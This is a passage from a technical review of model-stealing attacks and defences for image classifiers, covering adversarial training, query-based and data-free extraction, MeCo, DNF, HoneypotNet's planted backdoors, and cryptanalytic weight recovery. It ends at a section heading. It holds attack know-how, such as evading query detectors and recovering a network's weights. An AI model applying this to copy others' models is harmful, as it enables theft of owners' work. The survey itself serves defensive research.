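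The number of queries explains part of the difference. On the two datasets that both groups used, Jiang and colleagues sent 50,000 or 60,000 queries. With 50,000 queries on house numbers, Khaled and colleagues found that adversarial training changed the copy's accuracy by between −0.2 and +2.5 points, depending on the victim. When the attacker sends many queries, the two groups may disagree only about the direction of a small effect, and that direction could depend on the copy's architecture or the query images.

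The training method may matter too. Khaled and colleagues made their adversarial examples in advance, added them to the training set and retrained the model. Standard adversarial training is more demanding because it keeps making new examples against the current model. Adversarial training did not reduce the accuracy of their house-number victim models. The ordinary one was 96.1% accurate, and the adversarially trained ones were between 96.3% and 96.5% accurate. Neither group varied these conditions one at a time, so their results cannot show which matters most.

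### A worse copy of a worse model

If adversarial training lowers the victim's accuracy, it can lower the copy's by less, leaving the copy less accurate than before but closer to its victim. Suppose the victim's accuracy falls six points, from 92% to 86%, and the copy's falls four, from 80% to 76%. The copy then has $76/86 \approx 0.88$ of the victim's accuracy, up slightly from $80/92 \approx 0.87$.

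A thief who wants a working product cares about the copy's absolute accuracy, so this defence would do the thief some harm. But any change that makes the victim model less accurate could do the same, including stopping its training early. An owner who competes with the thief for customers cares more about the accuracy gap between the two models, which in this example has narrowed from 12 points to 10.

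Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the victim agree, can't be calculated from the ratio of their accuracies. A victim with 86% accuracy and a copy with 76% could agree on as few as 62% of inputs or as many as 90%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. Researchers therefore need to measure fidelity directly and report the victim's accuracy alongside the copy's.

This distinction could explain some of the drops that Jiang and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues found, but it does not explain Khaled and colleagues' results on house numbers. With 15,000 queries, the copy's share of its victim's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68 when the victim was PGD-trained, so the copy improved on both measures.

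Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report all three figures in *AMULET*, which presents a software library for testing how a defence against one attack affects a model's exposure to others. They adversarially trained victims with increasing budgets $\varepsilon$ and copied each one. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The first row comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, because the adversarial training experiment included no copy of an undefended victim.

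| Training budget $\varepsilon$ | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy's accuracy ÷ victim's | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 82.0% | 0.98 | 86.5% |
| 0.01 | 80.9% | 79.3% | 0.98 | 83.9% |
| 0.03 | 70.7% | 70.3% | 0.99 | 79.2% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 66.2% | 1.00 | 78.9% |
| 0.10 | 62.7% | 61.4% | 0.98 | 86.8% |

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.05 lowers the copy's accuracy by about 16 points, but it also lowers the victim's by about 17, so honest users lose at least as much accuracy as the thief.

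On the other three datasets, fidelity rose as the training budget increased from 0.01 to 0.10, going from 92.4% to 96.2% on Fashion-MNIST, from 95.3% to 98.3% on census records and from 87.9% to 99.7% on photographs of faces. Waheed and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may make models easier to steal by making their boundaries more predictable, but add that the effect could be an artefact of weak training.

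Their separate experiment gives a reason to doubt the conclusion. In it, the copy of an undefended census model had 99.1% fidelity, higher than at any level of adversarial training. The copy of an undefended face model had 94.6% fidelity, and only the strongest adversarial training gave a higher figure. The comparison is rough because the victim models in the two experiments had somewhat different accuracies. Still, it suggests that a little adversarial training may lower the copy's fidelity and that more may raise it again.

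The strongest adversarial training also produced some inaccurate victim models. The face model that was copied with 99.7% fidelity was only 66.0% accurate. It may have given nearly every face the same label, which any copy could learn to do. On CIFAR-10, the victim's accuracy at the largest budget had a standard error of 15 points, so the high fidelity there may come from a few failed training runs.

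### Attacks designed for robust models

Adversarial training is expensive, so a robust model is more valuable to steal. In *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, Li, Xu and colleagues showed that an ordinary stealing attack can copy an adversarially trained model's accuracy on normal images but almost none of its robustness. They then designed an attack called BEST (Boundary Entropy Searching Thief) to copy both accuracy and robustness.

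BEST queries the victim with uncertain examples, which are inputs on which the copy gives every class nearly the same probability. An input $x$ is $\delta$-uncertain for the copy $C$ if

$$\max_k C_k(x) - \min_k C_k(x) \le \delta$$

To make an uncertain example, the attack adds random noise to a natural image and then changes it in small steps, within a fixed distance of the original, until the copy's probabilities are close to uniform. The victim labels the result, the copy trains on that label, and the attack uses the updated copy to make new uncertain examples. Adversarial examples also lie near decision boundaries, but training on them tends to lower accuracy on natural images, and the copy can overfit to them and lose robustness as training goes on. Li and colleagues designed uncertain examples to avoid both problems.

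In the main test, the victim was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that returned hard labels. The thief had 5,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set, which the victim had not trained on, and started the copy from a model pre-trained on other photographs. The last column of the table gives the copy's accuracy when AutoAttack changes each pixel by up to 8 out of 255 levels.

| Queries | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Copy's accuracy under AutoAttack |
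|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 74.1% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Jacobian method | 64.0% | 71.4% | 12.1% |
| BEST | 71.5% | 82.3% | 29.1% |

These results partly support Jiang and colleagues. The Jacobian method, which makes the kind of synthetic queries that adversarial training is supposed to defend against, produced the copy with the lowest accuracy and fidelity. But a thief who wanted only accuracy could do better by sending the same images unaltered. The experiment did not include a victim trained without adversarial training, so it does not show how much that training contributed to the Jacobian method's poor result.

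Khaled and colleagues had reported that robustness does carry over to a copy made with ordinary images. But they tested the copies on adversarial examples made to fool the victims, and they suggest that such examples may fool a copy less. The near-zero figure comes from AutoAttack, a harder test that searches for changes that fool the copy itself, so it is the better guide to how robust such a copy is.

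BEST still needs images suited to the victim's task. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, removed that requirement. Their generator makes images that the copy assigns confidently to chosen classes, and it learns from the copy alone, so this stage uses no queries. The attack then alters the images to raise the entropy of the copy's probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty:

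$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x H(C(x_t))\big), \qquad H(C(x)) = -\sum_k C_k(x) \log C_k(x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. In a two-dimensional illustration, uncertain examples clustered where all the classes meet, while these high-entropy examples spread along the boundaries between classes and so traced more of the boundaries' shape.

The attack also sets no limit on how far an image may move from where it started. In a test by Yuan and colleagues with natural images from another dataset, adding a limit lowered the copy's accuracy from 50.1% to 48.9%, and its accuracy on adversarial examples from 19.0% to 15.9%. This supports the objection that a thief can respond to a more distant boundary by taking longer steps.

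The full attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 victim produced a copy with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the victim. Under AutoAttack, the copy scored 39.5% and the victim 47.9%. The copy reached 94% of the victim's accuracy and 82% of its robustness, although the attack used only hard labels and no natural images. Truong and colleagues' data-free attack did about as well on accuracy against an ordinary victim, but it used soft labels. The methods differ too much to show whether adversarial training made copying harder, but it clearly did not prevent it.

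The main obstacle was the number of queries. The attack used 38.4 million, which would cost about $38,000 to $77,000 at the prices quoted in *Knockoff Nets*. Halving the number of queries lowered the copy's accuracy by two to four points and its robustness by three to five. That many queries might also trigger a detector, although Li and colleagues report that BEST evaded one by randomly transforming the images before sending them.

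Adversarial training does more to limit what an attacker can do with a copy than to make the model harder to copy. Papernot and colleagues used a poor copy of MetaMind's classifier to make adversarial examples, and in their best attack most of these fooled the original. Yuan and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on an adversarially trained victim, changing each pixel by up to 8 levels, and only 24.6% of their examples succeeded. An attacker with the victim's own weights succeeded with 31.3%. The copy was nearly as useful as the original for preparing attacks, but the victim's robustness made most of them fail.

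## Can a model be trained against a simulated thief?

A developer who is mainly worried about theft can simulate the thief instead of relying on adversarial training. The developer trains a copy alongside the victim model and adjusts the victim until the copy performs poorly. Doing this exactly takes a great deal of computation, so published defences approximate it, or leave out the copy and simulate only the thief's queries. Some of these defences greatly reduce the accuracy of copies, mostly when the thief sends images unlike the victim's training data and trains on the victim's output probabilities (soft labels). They often protect less when the thief ignores those probabilities.

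### A training problem inside another

The developer must solve two problems together. In the inner problem, the thief trains a copy, with weights $\phi$, to match the victim's answers on a set of queries $Q$. In the outer problem, the developer chooses the victim's weights $\theta$ so that the victim is accurate on genuine data $D$ but the resulting copy is not.

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L\big(V_\theta(x), y\big) - \lambda\, L\big(C_{\phi^*(\theta)}(x), y\big)\Big]$$

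$$\text{where} \quad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[L\big(V_\theta(x), C_\phi(x)\big)\big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the developer values a bad copy relative to an accurate victim.

A toy example shows how the victim can influence the copy. Suppose the only genuine input is $x = 1$, where the victim must answer 1. The thief also queries $x = 2$, where the victim can give any answer $t$ because no honest user sends that input. The thief fits a copy of the form $C(x) = \phi x$ by least squares, which gives $\phi = (1 + 2t)/5$. If the victim answers $t = 2$, then $\phi = 1$ and the copy is correct at $x = 1$. If the victim answers $t = 0$, then $\phi = 0.2$ and the copy answers 0.2 there instead of 1.

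The example also shows two ways for the thief to get around the defence. A thief who queries only $x = 1$ gets a perfect copy whatever $t$ is. So does a thief whose copy has the form $\phi_0 + \phi_1 x$, which can fit both answers at once. The defence works only if the thief sends queries that honest users don't, and if learning the false answers makes the copy less accurate on other inputs.

In the toy example, the developer can read off how the copy responds to the victim: $\phi$ changes by 2/5 for each unit of $t$. For neural networks, the same quantity is

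$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\,\ell\big)^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\,\ell$$

where $\ell$ is the thief's training loss. The first factor is the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every weight of the copy. A copy with 20 million weights, about the size of the networks in many of these experiments, gives a matrix with $4 \times 10^{14}$ entries, or 1.6 petabytes at four bytes each. The formula also assumes that the copy has finished training, so the developer would have to retrain it after every update to the victim.

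The usual shortcut is to alternate, training the copy for a while, then the victim, then the copy again. But while the copy is fixed, its error on genuine data does not depend on the victim's weights, so the term meant to hurt the thief has no gradient. To get a gradient, the developer can track how a few of the copy's training steps depend on the victim, which takes extra memory, or use a substitute term that depends on both models directly. For example, the developer can train the victim to answer differently from the current copy on the thief's queries. In the toy example, that would push $t$ away from the copy's answer at $x = 2$.

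### Standing in for the thief's queries

The developer also has to guess $Q$, because the thief has not sent any queries yet. MISLEADER, a defence from 2025, does this with altered versions of the victim's own training images. It then uses a two-level objective of the kind above, which rewards the victim for answering genuine inputs faithfully and penalises it for the success of copies. Instead of deploying one network, it distils several with different architectures and combines them in an ensemble. A thief then has to fit one copy to the joint behaviour of several unlike networks. (Ensembles can also hide who was in the training data, but by a different mechanism.)

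Because MISLEADER uses altered training images, it does not have to assume that thieves send out-of-distribution queries. That assumption is often wrong, because few natural images are out-of-distribution for a model trained on a wide range of photographs, and a thief with a small budget has good reason to choose relevant images.

However, altered training images also resemble what honest users send, and the victim has to label those users' images correctly. It can safely distort mainly the probabilities of the other classes, so this approach should do less against a thief who uses only hard labels. The altered images also may not resemble the output of a data-free attack's generator. An ensemble also needs more computation. If three members answer every query, each answer takes three predictions, although distilled members can be smaller than the original.

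### Random answers to unfamiliar queries

Most earlier defences assume that a thief's queries look different from genuine ones. One such defence, the ensemble of diverse models (EDM), combines several networks that are meant to agree on genuine inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so that the thief receives inconsistent answers.

*Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) criticises EDM mainly for requiring the owner to store several models and to know what the thief's queries will look like. The paper's own defence, MeCo, uses one model and changes every query slightly before classifying it. A small network $h$ computes the change from the query $x$ and random noise $z$, and the victim then answers $V(x + h(x, z))$.

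Without further training, these changes would hurt honest users too. MeCo therefore trains the victim and $h$ together, using distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for the worst data distribution within some distance of the training distribution:

$$\min_{V,\,h} \; \max_{\mu:\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \| \mu_0) \le \beta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mu}\big[L\big(V(x + h(x,z)),\, y\big)\big]$$

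Here $\mu_0$ is the training distribution, KL measures how far the simulated distribution $\mu$ is from it, and $\beta$ limits that distance. A second condition keeps the victim's probabilities close to their values without the random change. In practice, each training step moves a batch of images in directions that raise the victim's loss, while a repelling term stops them from all becoming alike. The step then adds the random change and trains the victim to give the right labels despite it.

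Training with this objective makes the victim stable under random changes on inputs like its own data, but not on other inputs, where the changes can flip the label or shift the probabilities. This gives the thief bad training data, although the objective includes no simulated thief and does not directly reward harm to a copy.

MeCo also disrupts generator training in data-free attacks such as Truong and colleagues', because the thief has to estimate slopes by dividing a change in loss by a small nudge $\delta$. Suppose MeCo's noise shifts each loss by about 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.001. The error in the estimated slope is then about $0.01\sqrt{2}/0.001 \approx 14$, which could easily be much larger than the true slope.

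Because MeCo's answers are random, repeating a query helps the thief. Averaging 100 answers to the same query would cut the noise tenfold, but would take 100 times as many queries. The thief could then train on the victim's average answer, which is stable and may be good enough. This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that a thief who knows about the defence still has to copy a random function.

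AAUG, the attack-aware and uncertainty-guided defence in *Training A Secure Model against Data-Free Model Extraction* (2024), randomises the victim's weights instead of its inputs. During training, it makes the random changes as large as possible on simulated out-of-distribution images and as small as possible on the training data. Unlike MeCo, it trains directly for confusion on unfamiliar inputs. That should help against a thief who sends such inputs, but the defence depends more on the simulated images resembling the thief's real queries.

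### Sending unfamiliar queries out early

A network's early layers often contain too little information for reliable classification, and *Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (DNF; Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) exploits this. It freezes a trained classifier and attaches small extra classifiers, called exits, at several depths. A query passes through the network until an exit's highest probability reaches a threshold, which rises from 0.90 at the first exit to 0.96 at the fourth. The network then returns that exit's prediction and stops computing. For the main CIFAR-10 model, the exits add less than 0.5% to the number of weights.

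Training tries to make genuine images leave late, with good answers, and a thief's images leave early, with poor ones. For genuine images, the loss summed over the $N$ exits is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{genuine}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ I(X; Z_i) - I(Z_i; Y) + \alpha\, K(i)\, H\big(V_i(X)\big) \Big]$$

$Z_i$ are the features at exit $i$, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first two terms train the features to keep what predicts the label $Y$ and discard the rest of the image $X$. $H$ is the entropy of the exit's probabilities. $K(i)$ is $+1$ at the last exit, where training makes the model confident, and $-1$ at the others, where training makes it unsure. The loss for simulated thief images has the same terms with every sign reversed, so the early exits become confident on those images while the features become less useful for predicting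 labels. The simulated images come from a generator trained on a different image collection, and the first exit supplies their labels.

The exits separate the thief's images from genuine ones imperfectly. In a CIFAR-10 test, 55% of the thief's images left at the first exit, compared with 5% of genuine ones, but another 35% of the thief's images reached the last two exits. Most of the protection comes from the simulated images. In a test of the training loss, the thief's copy reached 78.9% accuracy when the developer left them out and 52.9% when the developer included them.

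DNF has no simulated thief in its main training loop either, but Luan and colleagues describe using one to choose the thresholds. An automatic search proposes a set of thresholds, trains the exits, steals the resulting model using a stand-in set of images and measures the copy's accuracy. This two-level problem is computationally feasible because it has only a few numbers to adjust. The choice of thresholds makes a modest difference, with the copy's accuracy ranging from 53.9% to 58.6% across four settings tested on CIFAR-10.

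Luan and colleagues also wanted to hide the victim's architecture. They gave the exits of an image classifier different internal sizes, from 80 to 160, and ran an attack that infers this size from how the answers to 300 images vary together. The attack returned 137, which matched none of the exits, although one had a size of 140.

### What happens if the thief ignores the probabilities

Luan and colleagues tested DNF and MeCo against several attacks. Two were data-free: Truong and colleagues' method, which uses soft labels, and DFMS-HL, which needs only hard labels and first trains its generator on synthetic or unrelated images. These attacks could make up to 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 200 million for CIFAR-100. The attack on the bird classifier sent 23,000 photographs of things other than birds, as in *Knockoff Nets*, and the Jacobian attack started from images like the victim's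 own. The table gives the copy's accuracy.

| Victim's task | Attack | Answers | No defence | MeCo | DNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Data-free | Soft | 87.4% | 51.7% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Data-free | Hard | 84.7% | 76.9% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Data-free | Soft | 58.7% | 29.6% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Data-free | Hard | 72.6% | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| 200 bird species | Photographs | Soft | 55.5% | 51.3% | 15.3% |
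| 200 bird species | Photographs | Hard | 31.3% | 29.4% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian | Soft | 56.6% | 50.0% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian | Hard | 49.9% | 48.2% | 44.2% |

Both defences generally have little effect on accuracy for honest users. The undefended CIFAR-10 victim was 94.9% accurate, compared with 94.2% under MeCo and 94.3% under DNF. On the birds, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 79.4% under MeCo and 80.1% under DNF. On CIFAR-100, DNF raised accuracy by two points. The defences also add little or no running time. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, the undefended model took 10.1 seconds and MeCo took 10.4. DNF took 6.4 seconds on genuine images, because most of them exited the network early. Two defences that alter the probabilities took 183 and 382 seconds.

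The first row shows the largest drop in the copy's accuracy, more than 33 points for both defences. But a thief who receives soft labels can discard the probabilities and run the hard-label attack instead, which produces a copy with about 77% accuracy against either defence. The fair comparison is therefore between the best attack without the defence and the best attack with it. By that measure, accuracy drops by only about 11 points on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 by 13 points for MeCo and 20 for DNF.

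DNF's result on the birds does not have this problem, because the copy is poor with either kind of answer. A thief who chose the photographs on which the copy was least certain still got a copy with only 17.0% accuracy. MeCo barely affects a thief who sends photographs. Zhenyi Wang, the first author of the MeCo paper, also worked on DNF, so this result does not come from a rival group.

Luan and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on the CIFAR-10 model. In one, the thief added the defence's entropy term to the copy's training, and in the other the copy also had early exits. The copies reached 57.6% and 59.1%, somewhat above the ordinary attack's 53.9% but far below the hard-label attack's 76.5%. Neither adaptive thief tried to discard misleading answers. A thief might be able to spot them by response time, because an answer from the first exit takes less computation than one from a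 later exit. A provider could delay answers so that they all take equally long, but users would then lose DNF's gain in speed.

Data-free attacks have also improved since then. In older attacks, the copy's accuracy fluctuates because the generator keeps changing the kind of images it makes, and a thief without real data cannot tell which version of the copy to keep. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) trains the generator by meta-learning, so that it adapts to the current copy in a few steps and its images change less overall. It reports steadier and more accurate copies on four image datasets. This attack appeared after MeCo and DNF, so the results above do not cover it.

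### Planting a backdoor in the copy

HoneypotNet lets the thief make an accurate copy but tries to plant a backdoor in it. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes the model give a label chosen in advance. The owner can use the trigger to show that a suspected model is a copy, or to make the copy fail.

Attackers usually plant backdoors by putting the trigger into a model's training images. In model stealing, the thief supplies the images, so the owner can influence only the answers. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gets around this with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that pushes almost any image towards one class. Such patterns often work on several networks because they share weaknesses.

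The owner keeps most of the victim unchanged and replaces only its last layer with a new "honeypot" layer. Training this layer takes 30 rounds of three steps:

1. A small network $S$ plays the thief and trains on the honeypot model's answers to ordinary photographs.
2. The owner adjusts the trigger $\delta$ until adding it to an image makes $S$ choose the target class $t$.
3. The owner adjusts the honeypot layer so that the new model $V_H$ still matches the original victim $V$ on ordinary images but also responds to the trigger:

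$$\min_{H} \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(V_H(x),\, V(x)\big) + L\big(V_H(x + \delta),\, t\big)\Big]$$

This method approximates a two-level problem by alternating between the levels, and it includes an actual simulated copy. The computation is manageable because the owner trains only one layer of the victim, the simulated copy is small, and the process uses only 5,000 images. The owner doesn't need the victim's training data. Over the rounds, the layer's ordinary outputs come to link the target class with the features that the trigger activates, and a copy that learns those outputs learns the link too.

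Wang and colleagues tested five attacks with 30,000 queries each, all using ImageNet photographs. They did not test data-free attacks. The table gives the results for the *Knockoff Nets* attack. The last column is the share of images with the trigger that the copy assigns to the target class.

| Victim's task | Victim's original accuracy | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Copy's accuracy, HoneypotNet | Trigger success on the copy |
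|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 83.0% | 82.3% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.6% | 52.7% | 50.6% | 85.7% |
| 200 bird species | 78.4% | 61.3% | 60.0% | 78.3% |
| 256 kinds of object | 77.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% | 79.1% |

The copies are nearly as accurate as before, so HoneypotNet does not prevent theft. But the backdoor carries over to the copies, with success rates between 57% and 92% across all the attacks and datasets. One of the five attacks used only hard labels, and its copies had success rates of about 79% or more. The new layer replaces the old one, so each answer takes almost no extra computation. The copies' high accuracy suggests that the honeypot model stays accurate too.

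To check a suspicious model, the owner sends it triggered images from other classes and measures the share it classifies as the target class. Wang and colleagues suggest a threshold of, for example, 10%. The share was below 2% for copies of undefended victims and at least 52% for copies of protected ones. Copies whose architecture differed from the victim's also inherited the backdoor, though the success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 52% to 97% depending on the architecture.

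A thief might look for the backdoor and try to remove it. Wang and colleagues tested one detection method, which could not separate triggered images from clean ones. They also tested a method that prunes suspicious neurons using 500 or 1,000 clean images, but the backdoor's success rate stayed high. They did not report any test in which the thief retrains the copy on correctly labelled images.

The defence may also create a risk for the owner. Wang and colleagues state that the backdoor poses no additional danger to the victim because it is only in the honeypot layer, but that layer produces the deployed model's answers and is explicitly trained to respond to the trigger. An outsider who discovered the trigger could use it against honest users. If the owner triggered a stolen copy, that could also harm people who rely on the thief's service without knowing where its model came from. Using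 the backdoor to check ownership seems safer, but the owner needs access to the suspected copy, which a thief can prevent by keeping it private.

### How the choice of attacker changes the result

A defence can look strong because the simulated thief was weak. The thief's strength depends partly on whether the copy starts from random weights or from a pretrained model, which has already learned from another large set of images. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, compared 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found this choice reported in only 18. Nine of these used random weights, seven used pretrained models, and two tried both.

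The effect can be large. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) ran 180 versions of a hard-label attack on each of three undefended CIFAR-10 victims. The table gives the copy's fidelity for one victim, whose accuracy was 93.6%. Some thieves had the same kind of images as the victim, and others used images made by Stable Diffusion, a public image generator.

| Thief's images | Queries | Fidelity, copy trained from scratch | Fidelity, pretrained copy |
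|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 51.0% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Generated | 1,000 | 24.6% | 66.3% |
| Generated | 45,000 | 68.3% | 77.3% |

The pretrained copy did much better with 1,000 queries, and the gap narrowed as the number of queries grew. The table probably overstates the effect of pretraining, because the two copies also had different architectures (SimpleNet and ResNet-18). Still, some of a pretrained copy's ability clearly comes from its pretraining, and no defence can remove that part. Given 45,000 images of the same kind as the victim's, a larger pretrained copy reached 96.7% accuracy, three percentage points above the victim.

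The generated images matter even more for the defences in this section. With 45,000 of them, the pretrained copy reached 77.1% accuracy. That many queries would cost $45 to $90 at the prices quoted in *Knockoff Nets*, while the 20 million queries in Luan and colleagues' data-free tests would cost at least $20,000. Stable Diffusion's pictures of the victim's classes are also much closer to genuine inputs than the output of a generator trained from noise. MeCo, AAUG and DNF are designed to confuse thieves who send unfamiliar images, so a thief who uses Stable Diffusion may avoid much of their effect.

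Neither Luan and colleagues nor HoneypotNet tested such a thief or compared the same attack with and without a pretrained copy. Some of Luan and colleagues' copies almost certainly were pretrained. One, a large vision transformer, reached 73.4% accuracy on 200 classes after only 10,000 queries, which would be very hard from random weights. DNF lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 56.0% with soft labels and from 63.6% to 49.0% with hard labels. This suggests that DNF can still reduce a pretrained copy's accuracy when the queries are photographs of other things.

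The choice of measure also affects how good a defence looks. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting fidelity as well as accuracy, but neither Luan and colleagues nor the HoneypotNet researchers do so. Fidelity can also mislead, because copies learn a victim's correct answers much better than its mistakes. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the copies that had the victim's architecture and were trained on the same kind of images matched 95% to 98% of the victim's correct answers but only 21% to 51% of its wrong ones. A defence that makes the victim less accurate will therefore tend to lower fidelity even if it hides nothing from the thief.

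Finally, researchers have to decide how many queries to allow the simulated thief. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed AI models in which outsiders often could not query the model at all, some models allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries, and unlimited access was also common. Data-free attacks typically use more than 100 queries for every image in the victim's training set. A thief with a pretrained model, a few thousand relevant images and a small budget is probably a more realistic threat to many companies than one who sends 20 million synthetic queries. However, the strongest results for MeCo and several of those for DNF come from tests against the second kind of thief.

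## Can training prevent the exact recovery of a network's weights?

A thief can try to calculate a model's weights from its answers, instead of training a copy to imitate it. Researchers call this cryptanalytic extraction because it borrows methods for recovering a cipher's secret key. *Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) proposed the first defence against it, now known as TraintoDefend, which trains neurons in the same layer to have similar weights. The existing attack had not succeeded against it after 48 hours. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) introduced SimBreak, a version of the attack with one step changed. SimBreak recovered the protected layer's weights, up to scale and sign, in all six networks tested.

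### How a change of slope reveals a neuron

A ReLU neuron adds a constant, called the bias, to a weighted sum of its inputs. It is on if the total is positive and off otherwise. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output changes with the input at a constant slope. The output is therefore piecewise linear, with pieces that meet where a neuron switches. The inputs at which a neuron's total is zero form its switching boundary, which is different from a decision boundary.

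A network with one hidden layer and one output computes

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where $w_j$ holds neuron $j$'s incoming weights, $b_j$ is its bias and $v_j$ is its outgoing weight. The slope at any point is the sum of $v_j w_j$ over the neurons that are on. If the input crosses the boundary of neuron $j$ alone, the slope changes by exactly $\pm v_j w_j$. The thief does not know $v_j$, but dividing one entry of this change by another cancels it and leaves the ratios between the neuron's weights, called its signature. The missing scale does not matter, because a ReLU network can be rescaled without changing its output. The missing sign does matter, because it determines on which side of the boundary the neuron is on.

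Take an invented network with two inputs and two neurons, A and B, which have nearly equal weights but different biases:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.02x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.1)$$

The thief keeps $x_1$ at 0 and raises $x_2$.

| $x_2$ | Neurons on | Slope along $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | (0, 0) |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | A | (3, 6) |
| Above 0.55 | A and B | (5.04, 10) |

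At 0.5 the slope changes by (3, 6), a ratio of 1 to 2, which matches A's weights. At 0.55 it changes by (2.04, 4), a ratio of 1.02 to 2, which matches B's. A thief who compared only the slopes at 0.4 and 0.6 would see a single change of (5.04, 10), whose ratio of 1.008 to 2 matches neither neuron. TraintoDefend aims to make neurons hard to tell apart in this way.

### From one neuron to the whole network

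The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* recovers a network one layer at a time:

1. Search along random lines for points where the slope changes, and locate each one by binary search.
2. Measure the slope on either side of each point to get a signature.
3. Group the signatures that come from the same neuron.
4. Work out each neuron's sign.
5. Use the recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next layer, and repeat.

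The thief has to group the measurements because they cannot see which neuron, or even which layer, caused a change of slope. Measurements of the same first-layer neuron agree with each other, but measurements of deeper neurons look unrelated when the thief treats them as first-layer ones. In deeper layers, a single measurement may miss some of a neuron's weights because some of the neurons that feed it are off, in which case the thief has to combine several partial signatures.

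This attack recovered a digit classifier with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The recovered network's output differed from the original's by at most $2^{-25}$, or about 0.00000003. The attack needs this precision because errors grow from layer to layer. An error of $10^{-6}$ in the first layer can become $10^{-4}$ in the second and prevent recovery of the third.

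### Making neurons alike

Attackers already had trouble with neurons that were similar to each other. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) altered the weights of two neurons whose signs were hard to recover. The attack chose the wrong sign with high confidence when they moved a neuron closer to its neighbours, and the right sign when they moved it further away.

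TraintoDefend makes neurons similar on purpose by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \|w_i - w_j\|^2$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $P$ is a set of pairs of neurons in the same layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two neurons switch together, a measurement mixes their weights, so the thief cannot tell them apart.

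The developer can limit the drop in accuracy by lowering $\lambda$ or penalising fewer pairs. For example, a layer of eight neurons has 28 pairs, and the developer might penalise 14 of them, chosen at random. The developer can also protect only the first layer, since the thief needs that layer to recover the others. None of these choices adds computation to the deployed model.

Kurian and Aysu tested the defence on seven networks trained on MNIST digits and six trained on random data. The attack recovered the undefended networks in between 14 minutes and 4 hours, but had not recovered any of the defended ones when the researchers stopped it after 48 hours. Accuracy on the digits changed by between −0.92% and +0.83%. However, the undefended digit networks were only 70% to 91% accurate, so the defence could affect the accuracy of a good classifier differently.

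The 48-hour limit is a weak test because it shows only that one version of the attack had not finished by then. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that the defence does not improve theoretical security. They also estimate the attack's chance of success as the share of possible inputs that lie between two neurons' boundaries, where one neuron is on and the other is off. For one network, this share fell from 0.74 to 0.0017. But an attacker does not have to find such an input by chance, because a binary search can find boundaries that are very close together.

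Their explanation also leaves out the biases. Two first-layer neurons with the same weights and no biases have the same boundary, because both boundaries pass through the origin. If their biases differ, the boundaries are parallel and the thief can cross them separately. Even two identical neurons would not be a problem for the thief, because crossing their shared boundary changes the slope by $(v_1 + v_2)w$, which has the same ratios as $w$, and a single neuron can replace both.

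Another weakness of the penalty, when it covers only the first layer, is that shrinking the weights lowers it. Dividing that layer's weights and biases by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten cuts the penalty a hundredfold without changing the network's answers. In one protected network, the first-layer weights shrank from a range of ±2.5 to ±0.2, so some of their apparent similarity may come from their smaller size. Size probably doesn't explain all of it, because the attack's estimated chance of success, which depends on weight ratios, also fell.

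### Why SimBreak gets past the defence

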